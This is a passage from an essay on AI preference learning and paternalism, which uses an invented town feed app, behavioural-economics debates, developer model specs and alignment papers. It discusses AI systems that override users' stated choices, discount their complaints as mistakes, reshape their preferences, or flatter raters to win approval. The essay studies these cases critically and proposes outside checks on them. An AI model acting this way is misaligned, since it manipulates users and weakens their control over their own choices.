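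They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, which means it got about 93% of the benchmark utility instead of 78%. Coffee is an easy case because one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else. The developer must also name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, and a group ten times smaller needs roughly ten times as much data overall for the same accuracy. Users who belong to no named minority get only the guarantee for some larger group.

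Full personalisation would give each user her own reward function. Few people provide enough comparisons to train a separate model, so developers usually estimate how much weight a user gives to a small set of shared components. This method misses any value those components don't cover. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and cite calls to limit personalisation. A developer could, for example, let users choose the tone and length of answers but give everyone the same facts about vaccines.

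## When does correcting people's preferences become undetected paternalism?

A system that learns what people want will sometimes act against what they say or do. This is paternalism when the system interferes with or overrides a person's choice for her own good. A feed that excludes mockery of a family isn't paternalistic towards readers who would enjoy it, because the exclusion protects the family. People usually know when a parent or a government overrides them, and they can object, but a learning system may treat an objection as further evidence that the person needs correcting.

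### Means and ends, advice and override

A vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over the mince pie in a cafeteria and takes a worse pudding because she doesn't know that the pie is sweet and contains no meat. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives this as a clear case of a mistake about means, since the customer knows what she wants but picks a poor way to get it. As in Bernheim and Rangel's approach, her choice is suspect because she misunderstood her options. Bernheim also requires that she would have chosen something else had she understood them.

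To correct the customer's ends, staff would have to decide that she should care less about sweet things or more about her health. Whether they are correcting her means or her ends, they can advise her, which leaves the choice to her, or override her.

| | Advice | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting means | Staff tell her that the pie contains no meat | Staff swap her pudding for the pie |
| Correcting ends | Staff tell her that health matters more than taste | Staff give her fruit, whatever she orders |

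Advice also produces evidence. If staff tell her about the pie and she still takes the other pudding, they learn that she probably doesn't want the pie. They wouldn't learn this by swapping the puddings.

The line between means and ends is less firm than the table makes it look. Staff who hand her fruit could say that she wants a long life and has chosen a poor means to it. The more general the end, the more of her choices an observer can describe as poor means. If the end is a good life, that could include almost any choice.

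### The argument, premise by premise

In an invented case, an anonymous survey finds that 90 of the town's 100 residents regret reading the feed after midnight, and the other ten don't. The town's app starts hiding all posts between midnight and 6 a.m. One resident complains. An argument with three premises and a conclusion says that the app can't tell from its own data whether it is helping her:

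1. To act on an inferred value against what someone says or does, the learner must count that statement or act as a mistake.
2. What counts as a mistake depends on an assumption that the data do not settle.
3. The learner can count protest and avoidance as mistakes under the same assumption.
4. So the learner's fit to its data cannot show whether it is helping people or imposing on them.

The first premise holds as long as the app is acting for the resident's own sake and not to protect a neighbour. It doesn't require the app's designers to consider her irrational. Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025), in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, describe a man called Alfons who wants a long and healthy life but takes cake in a cafeteria because he is hungry and the salad is in a less prominent place. They say this may be the best he can do in the circumstances, yet they think swapping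 the cake and the salad could help him. Anyone who makes the swap still has to treat his choice of cake as a poor guide to what he wants, so "mistake" in the first premise has to cover cases like his.

The second premise follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about behaviour. Nearly everyone shares some assumptions about mistakes, but people can disagree about whether late-night reading is a mistake. The neighbours' regret is only indirect evidence about the resident who complained.

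The third premise is the weakest because it depends on how the designers build the error model. Suppose the resident asks for her posts back at noon, four weeks after the change. Before her request, the app assigns a 90% probability that she is one of the people who regret late-night reading. The table shows how her request would change that probability under three error models.

| What the error model assumes about complaints | Chance of a complaint if she regrets late reading | Chance if she doesn't | Probability of regret after the complaint |
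|---|---|---|---|
| People complain about any lost habit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 90% |
| Complaints come from craving | 0.7 | 0.35 | 95% |
| People who regret it stop complaining within four weeks | 0.1 | 0.7 | 56% |

Under the first model, her complaint makes no difference. Under the second, each complaint makes the app more confident that she needs the restriction. The third premise is true of both, but it is false of the third model, where a complaint can be evidence against the model's prediction. If she complains again a month later, and the second complaint is independent evidence, the probability of regret falls to about 16%.

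When people avoid a system that corrects their preferences, the reason can be unclear. A resident who opens a rival app at 1 a.m. may be relapsing, or she may be using it because it still gives her what she wants. If the system's error model labels every such visit a relapse, the system can't learn from those visits that its correction was wrong.

Krautwurm and Wichardt's theory shows how easily even a careful defender of intervention can discount objections. They expect some people to resent interventions that help them, a reaction psychologists call reactance. They also argue that a person always believes she is making the best available choice at the time, so she can acknowledge the benefit only afterwards. Lasting resentment would count against this prediction if the theory set a deadline, but without one its defenders can always say that she needs more time.

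The second premise also applies to the third error model in the table. Its figures assume that a calm request at noon is better evidence of what the resident wants than her reading at 1 a.m. Most people would probably accept this, but it is still a normative assumption. The designers could also respond to her persistent complaints by switching to the craving model, so those complaints can refute the error model only if the designers hold its predictions fixed.

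When the third premise is true, the conclusion follows, and the override may even cause the good fit. Once the app hides the posts, nobody reads them after midnight, just as a model that assumes nobody wants them would predict. This doesn't show that the app is harming the resident. The argument also applies to an app that takes every click at face value, which can fit its data perfectly while 90 residents keep regretting their late nights.

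### Ten shift workers

The ten residents who don't regret late-night reading work night shifts. For them, 1 a.m. is the middle of the working day, and the feed is what they read on their break. Suppose that hiding the posts gives each of the other 90 residents a gain of 1 and costs each shift worker L, measured in units that are comparable between people. The total changes by:

90 × 1 − 10 × L

Total welfare rises if each shift worker loses less than 9. If each loses 5, total welfare rises by 40 and average welfare by 0.4. A town that maximises total welfare would then keep the restriction.

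If every resident had rated the app 6 out of 10 before the change, the 10 shift workers would now rate it 1 and the other 90 residents 7, for an average of 6.4. The average would be the same if all 100 residents had gained 0.4. If the shift workers then deleted the app, the average among the remaining users would rise to 7, and someone watching only that number would conclude that the policy had worked even better than expected.

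Looking at individual ratings would reveal ten unhappy people, but not why they are unhappy. Their reading history would mislead, because shift workers probably read more after midnight than anyone else, and an error model that treats late-night reading as impulsive would identify them as the residents who most need the restriction. The pattern would disappear if the app measured time since each person woke up instead of clock time. But somebody would have to think of night shifts first, and the survey reported only the number of people without regrets.

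Krautwurm and Wichardt acknowledge that an intervention can benefit people on average, or benefit most of them, and still hurt some. They therefore doubt that any single intervention could suit everybody.

### "As judged by themselves"

*Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, proposed changing how options are presented, without removing any, to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Placing the salad in front of the cake is one such nudge. The town's app goes further, because residents cannot get the posts back.

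The phrase leaves open which judgement counts. Alfons may want the cake at the counter, wish at three o'clock that he had eaten salad, and be glad again that he had the cake when he thinks about his stressful week. Krautwurm and Wichardt cite a 2019 paper by Petr Špecián that describes this difficulty as a paradox. A paternalist has to identify preferences that differ from those a person acts on and also show that they are the person's own.

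Many behavioural economists tried to solve this by reconstructing consistent preferences from inconsistent choices. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues, for example, fitted a model to people's choices between gambles. The model included an exaggerated dislike of losses and a distorted sense of probability. The researchers treated both as biases, removed them, and used what was left to measure welfare. In the terms used for AI systems, treating them as biases was a choice of error model.

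Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016, and Sugden developed the criticism in a 2018 book. As Thoma explains it, they think the approach's proponents imagine an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what she does. Their first objection is that psychology doesn't support this picture. If people tend to take whichever snack is at eye level, its position probably draws their attention to some of its features. The same process explains their choice whether the chocolate or the banana is at eye level, so there is no basis for attributing one choice rather than the other to the inner agent.

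The second objection is that a perfectly rational person might be inconsistent too. She may have to choose between a snack that is healthy and tasty but expensive, one that is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and one that is cheap and healthy but bland. If her desires for health, taste and low cost are too vague to determine which snack she prefers, she has no hidden ranking to recover.

Sugden proposes that we stop judging which option is best for a person and instead count her as better off whenever she gains options without losing any. By this standard, hiding posts is never an improvement. But the standard doesn't determine whether someone is better off when she gains some options and loses others. For example, it doesn't determine whether the residents would be better or worse off if the app replaced late-night posts with audiobooks.

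Thoma accepts much of the criticism but thinks it goes too far. She poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to correct choices by appeal to hidden preferences. If these preferences are real mental states, people act against their own better judgement every time the position of a snack affects what they take, which is implausible. If they are only what a person would prefer under ideal conditions, they may not reflect what that person cares about now. Thoma proposes judging choices by the desires behind them, such as wanting food to be cheap or healthy. A choice can then be a mistake by the person's own standards, as the vegetarian's was.

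Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two other critics of behavioural paternalism, argued in 2020 that if people form their preferences only as they choose, paternalists have no fixed standard for calling a choice deficient. Thoma replies that this assumes preferences are the only possible standard, when desires that exist before the choice could also serve as one. That seems right, but it helps a paternalist only when those desires clearly favour one option, and Thoma thinks they often don't. She also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to override the choice, and says that clear evidence of a mistake is hard to get "short of talking to the agent".

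Under Thoma's standard, the town's app could correct a post that advertised a forty-minute video as five minutes long. It would have much less reason to hide posts from a resident who knew what she was opening, even if she regretted it the next morning. Her wish for company at 1 a.m. and her wish for sleep may both be real, and there may be no fact about which should take priority.

Krautwurm and Wichardt are more willing to choose between such wishes. They divide a person's goals into terminal ones, such as health and friendship, and instrumental ones, such as eating vegetables or joining a team. People can't work out how every small choice affects their health, so they use instrumental goals as shortcuts. Their preferences at any moment depend on which of these goals the situation brings to mind. Alfons, for example, normally eats well but joins his friends for fast food. His long-run pattern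 of behaviour reveals his terminal goals, and an intervention that moves him back towards that pattern needn't impose anyone else's values.

This gives an outsider a reason to rank some of a person's goals above others, which a plain list of preferences doesn't. But the long-run pattern still needs interpreting. If a resident has read the feed past midnight most nights for five years, late-night reading is part of her pattern, and the app would need some further reason to treat sleep as her goal and reading as a lapse. Krautwurm and Wichardt themselves point out that someone who regularly eats cake may be relieving stress, which could be good for her health overall, so even if her goal is health, eating the cake could be either a mistake or a sensible way to pursue it.

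They also extend the argument to compulsory health insurance and pension incentives, because people's goals tend to change with age. A 25-year-old who cares little about her old age may care a great deal at 60. The intervention serves a goal she doesn't yet have, so it is harder to describe as correcting her choice of means. They conclude that effective paternalism is possible in theory but difficult in practice. They also doubt that asking people in a calm moment would solve this, because a calm moment is an unusual situation too and people may give answers that make them look good.

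In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) compares three positions by how well they serve people's welfare. Coercive paternalists favour bans and mandates, libertarian paternalists favour nudges, and antipaternalists would at most help people become better at choosing. He argues that nudges often have an advantage over bans when people differ from one another, and that the case for bans is stronger when all or most people make mistakes. If people differ, are well informed and have no relevant biases, he sees good reason to leave them alone.

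Sunstein's first two conditions apply to the town, since most residents make what they consider a mistake and ten differ from the rest. Suppose the app adds a switch that brings the posts back. All ten shift workers use it and lose nothing. Thirty of the other 90 residents also turn it on, at midnight, and regret it. The remaining 60 gain 1 each, for a total of 60. Hiding the posts from everyone produces 90 − 10L, where L is each shift worker's loss, so it is the better policy only if L is less than 3. No one can work out L from the app's reading records, so those records don't show which policy is better.

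This approach doesn't answer the objection about the inner rational agent, because we already have to know what makes each person's life better to compare policies by welfare. But it makes the disagreement easier to investigate. People who can't agree on what a "true" preference is might still agree that a shift worker who has lost her only entertainment on a break is worse off.

### The harm in deferring to every impulse

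An antipaternalist could tell the town to hide nothing and let residents manage their own nights. The 90 residents would then lose the gain of 1 each that the restriction gave them, as much in total as ten shift workers losing 9 each. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein has the coercive paternalists ask their opponents whether they want people lying in ditches. The question is rude but fair, since people do make choices that ruin their lives, and a system isn't neutral if it helps them do so faster.

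A designer who declines to correct people's preferences still influences them. As Sunstein points out, every website has a design. A feed has to put something first and do something when a post ends. If the next post loads automatically, some people who would have stopped at a "more" button will keep reading.

Antipaternalists have good replies. What looks to an outsider like weakness may be enjoyment. In Sunstein's version of their argument, some people may just really like brownies and fudge. People also learn from their own mistakes, which they can't do if someone always prevents those mistakes. And those in charge, whether in governments or companies, may lack knowledge or have bad motives. For example, a company whose app hides late-night posts for users' benefit could hide a competitor's posts and give the same reason.

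These replies support caution about overriding people, but they don't justify treating every click as a considered judgement, and antipaternalists needn't do so. Many of them favour "boosts", which aim to improve people's general ability to choose, for example by teaching statistics or financial skills. For the residents, a boost might be a lesson in how feeds hold attention. It wouldn't interfere with the shift workers' breaks, but it might do little for somebody who already knows how feeds work and can't stop using them.

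### What two developers tell their chatbots to do

Chatbot developers face the same choice between deferring and correcting whenever a user asks for something that may not be good for her. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. It says they should consider a user's immediate request, the goal behind it, any unstated standards, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her long-term wellbeing. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model considers unwise, the model should say so but still try to fix it her way.

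The constitution also uses reflective preferences to judge when users rely on Claude too much. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should just write it unless she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about her having other support.

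In the coding case, the user has stated the goal that decides the matter. In the emotional case, the model may have to infer that dependence isn't in the user's interest, and then all the premises of the argument apply. If she says she is fine and wants no advice about friends, she could be right, or her answer could be a sign of her dependence. The constitution limits such guesses by telling the model not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, to ask when a request is ambiguous, and to avoid moralising. How much these limits help depends on how well training instils them, and Askell and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour may not always match the document.

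One of their examples resembles the shift-worker case. A user says she is a nurse and will sometimes ask about medications and potential overdoses. The model can't check her claim. If it refuses, it may be paternalistic towards a professional, and if it answers, it may endanger someone at risk. Askell and colleagues think it should answer, with care, unless the business deploying the model has given other instructions or the context makes her claim implausible. Because many people may send much the same message, the model's response is in effect a policy for all of them, whether they are nurses or people in danger.

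OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions on a very broad scale. So when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification.

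OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets firm limits for serious dangers, but much of its guidance consists of defaults that users or developers can change. It describes these defaults as helpful in many cases but not for all users and contexts. In the town, hiding late-night posts would be a default, and a shift worker could turn it off. This protects her if she knows that the default exists and can change it. It protects less well the resident who turns it off at midnight and regrets it.

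OpenAI still judges users' interests to some extent. It says it intends to train its models' responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep that commitment, somebody has to decide which time is beneficial, and in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, you can't tell that from the length of a session.

OpenAI also published test scenarios that check whether its models follow the Spec. These tests can show that a model applies a default as written, but a model could pass them all even if the default made ten people in a hundred worse off.

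### Positive alignment and consent

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *Positive Alignment*. They argue that most alignment research tries to prevent harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that AI systems should also actively support human flourishing. They think training on preferences isn't enough for this because users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. They compare a good system to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want better judgement than their own but keep the final decision.

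They don't choose one theory of flourishing, and the theories they list could lead to different conclusions about the town's app. If a good life consists of pleasure, an enjoyable hour at 1 a.m. counts in favour of the feed. If it consists of satisfying informed desires, including desires about what to desire, a resident's wish to be someone who sleeps may count for more. A third theory holds that some things, such as close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want them, so the answer might depend on whether she is reading her friends' posts. A fourth holds that virtues such as self-mastery matter, so it might be better for her to learn to close the app than to have it close itself.

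Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system with hidden moral assumptions could be paternalistic, pushing users towards a narrow set of values and presenting this as kindness. They focus on who decides, distinguishing "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her larger goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Some people might choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others one that encourages their long-term development.

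Consent is a strong reply to the argument about undetected paternalism. If a resident asks the app at noon to hide posts after midnight and to ignore her if she objects, the app still counts her midnight objection as a mistake, but it does so on an assumption she supplied. Sunstein similarly distinguishes making a choice from choosing whether to make it. If someone would rather not decide every night whether to keep reading, sparing her the decision respects what she wants.

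However, the consent has to be real. A resident who accepts a long list of terms to get to the feed has not meaningfully adopted an error model. A persuasive system could also talk her into authorising one.

Even genuine consent can go out of date. Suppose she gives the app her instruction in February, when she works in an office, and moves to night shifts in March. At 1 a.m. on her first break, she opens the feed, finds it empty and asks for her posts back. The app ignores her request because she told it in February to ignore such requests.

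## What checks from outside the learner could catch a wrong inference?

The resident who moved to night shifts can't get her posts back by complaining, because the app counts her complaints as mistakes. Evidence that the app is wrong about her has to come from somewhere else. The town could ask her later whether she is glad of the restriction, or set her February instruction to expire. It could also track who leaves, consult people the app has never learned from, test the app's model of its users, or give residents a vote and a right of appeal.

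### Asking people afterwards

Suppose the town surveys residents six months after the app started hiding posts, and most are glad that it did. They may be sleeping better. But the app may also have changed what they think about reading at night, in which case it partly caused their approval.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories. Bob starts as a sceptic, who scores each day without conspiracy posts at 10 and each day with them at −100. One day with conspiracy posts turns him into a believer, who scores each day with them at 100 and each day without them at −100. A day without them turns him back into a sceptic. The table shows his total scores over ten days.

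| What the feed does | Total according to Bob the sceptic | Total according to Bob the believer | Total if Bob scores each day as it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows conspiracy posts | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Shows them every day | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

If the feed's owners ask Bob at the end, leaving him alone scores 100 and converting him scores 1,000, because by then he is a believer. Adding up his daily scores also favours converting him, provided the feed runs for at least three days. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots has a similar weakness. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information.

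Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob and for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad it did and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Counting only a person's original view would rule out nudging Diana, and no rule based only on the scores can treat the two cases differently. Judging her change of mind better than his requires a normative assumption.

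Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a rule about whose view counts. The table applies them to Bob, who starts as a sceptic; Diana, who starts tired; and Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life.

| Whose view counts | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's view each day | Converts him | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
| The person's view at the end | Converts him | Nudges her | Pushes him to write until the last step |
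| The person's view at the start | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him to write |
| The views the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him to write |
| The person's view each day, but the system must not change how those views develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| The person's view today, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him to write |
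| One view that the designer picks | Depends on the view | Depends on the view | Depends on the view |
| Every view the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |

Counting only the starting view protects Bob if he is a sceptic when the system learns what he wants. If he is already a believer, the system will keep him one and convert him back if he drifts away. Ignoring the future removes the reward for slowly reshaping people, but it favours clickbait, which raises today's clicks and loses readers' trust later. The two rules that leave all three people alone are safe because they do nothing here, so Diana never gets any help. A feed can't do nothing, because it has to put some post first.

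These are toy examples with invented scores. Adding up daily scores also assumes that a sceptic's 100 and a believer's 100 mean the same thing. The examples show that each rule can go wrong or be too cautious, but not how often that will happen. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every score. They argue that this strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

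Later disapproval is more informative than later approval. If residents still resent the restriction after six months, they do so even though the app has had every opportunity to change their minds. If they approve, the town should also check what they said before the restriction began, because a resident who wanted it in advance and is still glad of it gives much better evidence than one who only came to approve of it later. However, requiring approval at both times would rule out nudging Diana.

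### Limiting how far a system may change people

Designers could also limit how much a system changes people, whether or not they approve afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- **Coherence.** It must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals and her values.
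- **Endorsement.** She must not reject the result when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence.** It must not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Accurate beliefs.** It must not, on average, make her more mistaken about facts that affect her preferences.
- **Open options.** The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must preserve her ability to choose.

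They measure influence at each moment by comparing two forecasts:

Influence = distance between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline

They then cap the influence both at each moment and in total over time. Suppose a resident would keep rating angry posts 5 out of 10 if her feed showed the newest posts first. With the town's feed, her rating rises to 5.5, 6 and 6.5 over three months. The gaps are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so a cap of 1 on each month's gap would stop the feed in the third month.

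In Kanwal and Tran's formula, the cap at each moment limits the size of the gap, although they describe it as a limit on speed. A rating could jump from 5 to 6 overnight and pass, but would fail if it drifted slowly to 6.5. Comparing averages can also hide changes. If half the residents raised their ratings by 3 points and half lowered them by 3, the town would find no influence when it applied the formula to the average rating.

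The constraint on beliefs uses information that Bob's and Diana's scores leave out. The conspiracy posts convert Bob by making him believe false things, whereas Diana can come to like exercise without any false belief. A system under this constraint could therefore nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But somebody has to judge which beliefs are false, and the constraint doesn't stop a feed from making a resident furious using only accurate posts.

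The endorsement constraint relies on the person's view at the end, so it has the weakness shown in Bob's case. What counts as influence also depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. If the baseline is the town's ordinary feed, hiding posts after midnight counts as influence. If it is life without a feed, the late-night reading may itself result from the feed's influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention may be wrong for people with an addiction, since it treats the addiction as the normal course of events.

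Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and their system has to infer the preferences it is not supposed to change. For an outside check, the town could show randomly chosen residents the newest posts first and have an independent organisation survey both them and the other residents.

### Consent in advance

Requiring advance consent would catch corrections that nobody asked for, but an example from Carroll and colleagues shows that earlier consent can conflict with what a person later wants. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would put her earlier wishes above her current ones, but helping would defeat the purpose of her original instruction, which she gave for exactly this situation.

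Giving the earlier self priority works badly if the system has already influenced that self. Bob the believer would gladly instruct the system to keep showing him conspiracy posts even if he later stopped believing in them. Giving the later self priority works badly if the system changes what the person wants in the meantime. In a second version of Alice's story, the assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her to eat well. She ends up content with her unhealthy diet, though the earlier Alice might have been horrified. Letting people cancel their earlier instructions keeps them from being bound by outdated ones, but it also gives the system a reason to talk them into cancelling.

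The town's app would work better if a resident could cancel her instruction at any time but the change took effect 24 hours later, so that she could commit herself for tonight and still be free to change the instruction for later nights. An office worker who cancels on impulse at midnight could withdraw the cancellation the next day, before it takes effect. The resident who moved to night shifts would lose one night's reading and then get her posts back. The instruction could also expire every three months unless she renews it, and the app could stay silent while she decides.

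These rules still wouldn't show whether Alice had been right to give the instruction. Carroll and colleagues use her case to pose the question and don't test any answer on real people. Advance consent also protects unusual people only if each person gives it separately. If the town asked all 100 residents to accept one policy and went with the majority, the shift workers would be bound by an instruction they had voted against.

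### Opting out and leaving

A resident can leave the app without first changing what it has inferred about her values. The company will notice that it has lost a user, even if the app labels her departure a relapse. But how many people leave depends on how easy it is to leave.

Suppose 2% of residents leave the app in an ordinary month. If half of the ten shift workers leave after the app starts hiding posts, and everyone else leaves at the usual rate, the total rises to about 7%. But suppose the council announces road closures only in the feed, so just one shift worker leaves. The total is then about 3%, which the town could easily mistake for chance, even though the shift workers are just as unhappy.

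People may also stay with a service that makes them worse off. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised trial before the 2018 American election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They had not left on their own, so a low exit rate would have been poor evidence that Facebook served them well. But the trial measured an average effect, so some users may have been better off with Facebook.

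Letting people switch off a single correction gives more precise information, since they can object to the midnight rule without giving up road closures. But a count of opt-outs can exaggerate the objections. In the earlier example, 40 residents used the switch that brings the posts back, but only the ten shift workers were better off, and the town couldn't tell that from the count. The town could ask all 40 at noon the next day whether they wanted to leave the switch on.

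The company controls where the switch is and how many screens a user must go through to leave, so it can reduce the number of people who use the switch and the number who leave without helping anyone. A system that changes people's preferences can also reduce both numbers, because the people it has changed may not want to leave.

### A panel the system never learns from

Engineers test a model on data they kept out of its training, because a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. The town could test the app in the same way. An independent body would choose residents at random, give them time and information as in a deliberative poll, and record what they conclude about their own late-night reading. The app would predict each person's conclusion without seeing it, and engineers would never use these conclusions for training.

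This check can reveal a mistake that nobody has complained about. It can also give the engineers reasons that no accuracy score would contain, such as a panel member saying "I work nights".

A small panel can miss small groups, though. If the town picks 20 of its 100 residents at random, there is about a 10% chance that none of the ten shift workers is among them. The most likely number is two. If the app predicts that everyone regrets late-night reading, it will be wrong about only those two, and 90% accuracy may look good enough. In a city where one person in a hundred works nights, a panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The organisers should therefore look into every wrong prediction and recruit extra people from groups whose lives differ from the majority's.

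A panel also becomes a less reliable check the more engineers reuse it. If they try 20 equally bad versions of the app, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the engineers keep adjusting the app until it passes, they are in effect training it on the panel, so the town needs new panel members for each important test.

Even if the members' judgements are kept out of training, the app may have shaped the views of those who use its feed every day. Members who have never used it may not know what they are judging, as Diana didn't before she exercised. The town could include both kinds of people and compare their conclusions. It would still be assuming that considered judgements are better evidence than clicks, but residents could see that assumption and dispute it.

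The deliberative polls described earlier show that ordinary people will do this kind of work, but the organisers used them to measure opinions rather than to test a learner. Blair, Larson and Law came closer to such a test when they tried their personal reward models on new cases, but the people who labelled those cases had also taught the models.

### Testing the model of people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot's goal is to serve her, and it has to infer what she wants from her orders. It assumes that the value of an action is a weighted sum of the action's features, estimates the weights, and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

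A robot can do better than one that always obeys a person if its model of her is right. If a resident asks for local reporting on nine evenings and taps angry posts on the tenth, the robot may correctly treat the tenth order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. If she makes more mistakes, she eventually gains more from a robot that departs from her orders, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants.

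These results depend on the robot knowing which features matter to her. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. The app that measures clock time but not time since waking is missing a feature in this way. Irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually learned to make the best choices. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward too many features rather than too few.

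Misjudging how often a person makes mistakes can change the behavior of the "optimal" robot, which averages over all the weights she might have, but not the behavior of a robot that picks the weights under which her orders are most likely.

To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received:

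Score = orders it would have followed / orders in the trial period

A robot that has seen only one order and picks the likeliest weights will choose weights that make that order the best action, unless no such weights exist. If the rate at which it obeys first orders isn't close to 1, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, and it should simply obey from then on.

For example, suppose a resident can ask for 0, 5 or 10 angry posts a day, and the model's only feature is the number of angry posts. Under this model, 10 is best if she likes them and 0 is best if she dislikes them, so 5 can never be the single best choice. If she asks for 5 on four days out of ten because she also wants variety, the score is 0.6 and the robot should follow her orders.

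This test improved the simulated robot's results when its model lacked features, and did no harm when nothing was missing. But a model can pass the test and still be wrong. If a shift worker asks for posts at 1 a.m. every night, a model with a feature for late-night posts can explain all her orders perfectly. The score doesn't show whether that feature measures what she wants or a craving she regrets. Milli and colleagues assume that errors are random, so their robot would also treat the other 90 residents' nightly reading as what they want. So the test gives some protection against a robot overriding people without good reason, but it doesn't stop the robot from serving their bad habits.

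The town could also publish the app's predictions before the restriction starts, so that the engineers can't quietly switch to another error model when people keep complaining. Both tests should run separately for each resident, since the average score can be good even if the model doesn't fit ten of them.

### Who may authorise a correction?

Even an accurate inference doesn't give a company the right to act on it. If the app's owners are right that 90 of the 100 residents regret their late nights, somebody must still decide whether the owners may change the feed for all 100.

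Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the people affected should set an AI's norms or leave this to experts. If we knew which norms were correct, we could justify imposing them by showing that they were correct. We don't, so supporters of democracy hope that giving everyone a say can justify the norms instead. They often argue that experts would otherwise coerce users. Steingrüber and Baum break that argument into four claims, each of which needs its own defence:

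1. The people who set an AI's norms can coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts have no other way to prevent it.

They examine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily buy meat herself or use another assistant, they think nobody has coerced her, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the people who set its norms may well be coercing her. By this standard, hiding the town's posts at midnight is minor if residents can read them elsewhere, but more serious if the feed is the only source of local news.

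Experts might also justify a decision of their own by weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. If they gave 60% to a theory that scores the restriction at +1 and 40% to one that scores it at −3, the weighted total would be −0.6, and they should leave the posts alone. The town would then have to decide whether it trusted those weights.

Democratic procedures face two objections. The first is that the rules of a vote rest on moral assumptions, such as that every vote counts equally, and a vote held under those rules can't justify them. The second is that if people disagree deeply, the norms they all accept may be too limited to govern a system. The second objection is weaker in the town's case, because all 100 residents might agree that people may have the app hide their own posts but not a neighbour's, and that would settle the dispute.

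Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor voters may be enough on their own. They favour combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all follow the same norms. That is sensible, but an inference can be wrong even when the vote is sound, and vice versa. If residents voted 90 to 10 to hide the posts, the restriction would have democratic authority, but the app would still be wrong about the ten shift workers.

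With a right to contest the inference, one of those ten could be heard without winning a majority. The app would have to tell her that it was hiding posts, what it had inferred about her, and which assumption led to that inference. A person would hear her case without relying on the app's error model, and the app would restore the posts in the meantime. If she won, the town would look for others in her position, so one complaint could help all ten.

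People can contest only the inferences they know about. The man in Zhao and colleagues' study knew what the system had inferred about his cooking and disputed it, but residents cannot object when a feed moves posts down the page without their knowledge. Appeals also favour people with time and confidence, and someone whose preferences the system has already changed may see no reason to appeal.

The table compares the checks. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments above, not measurements.

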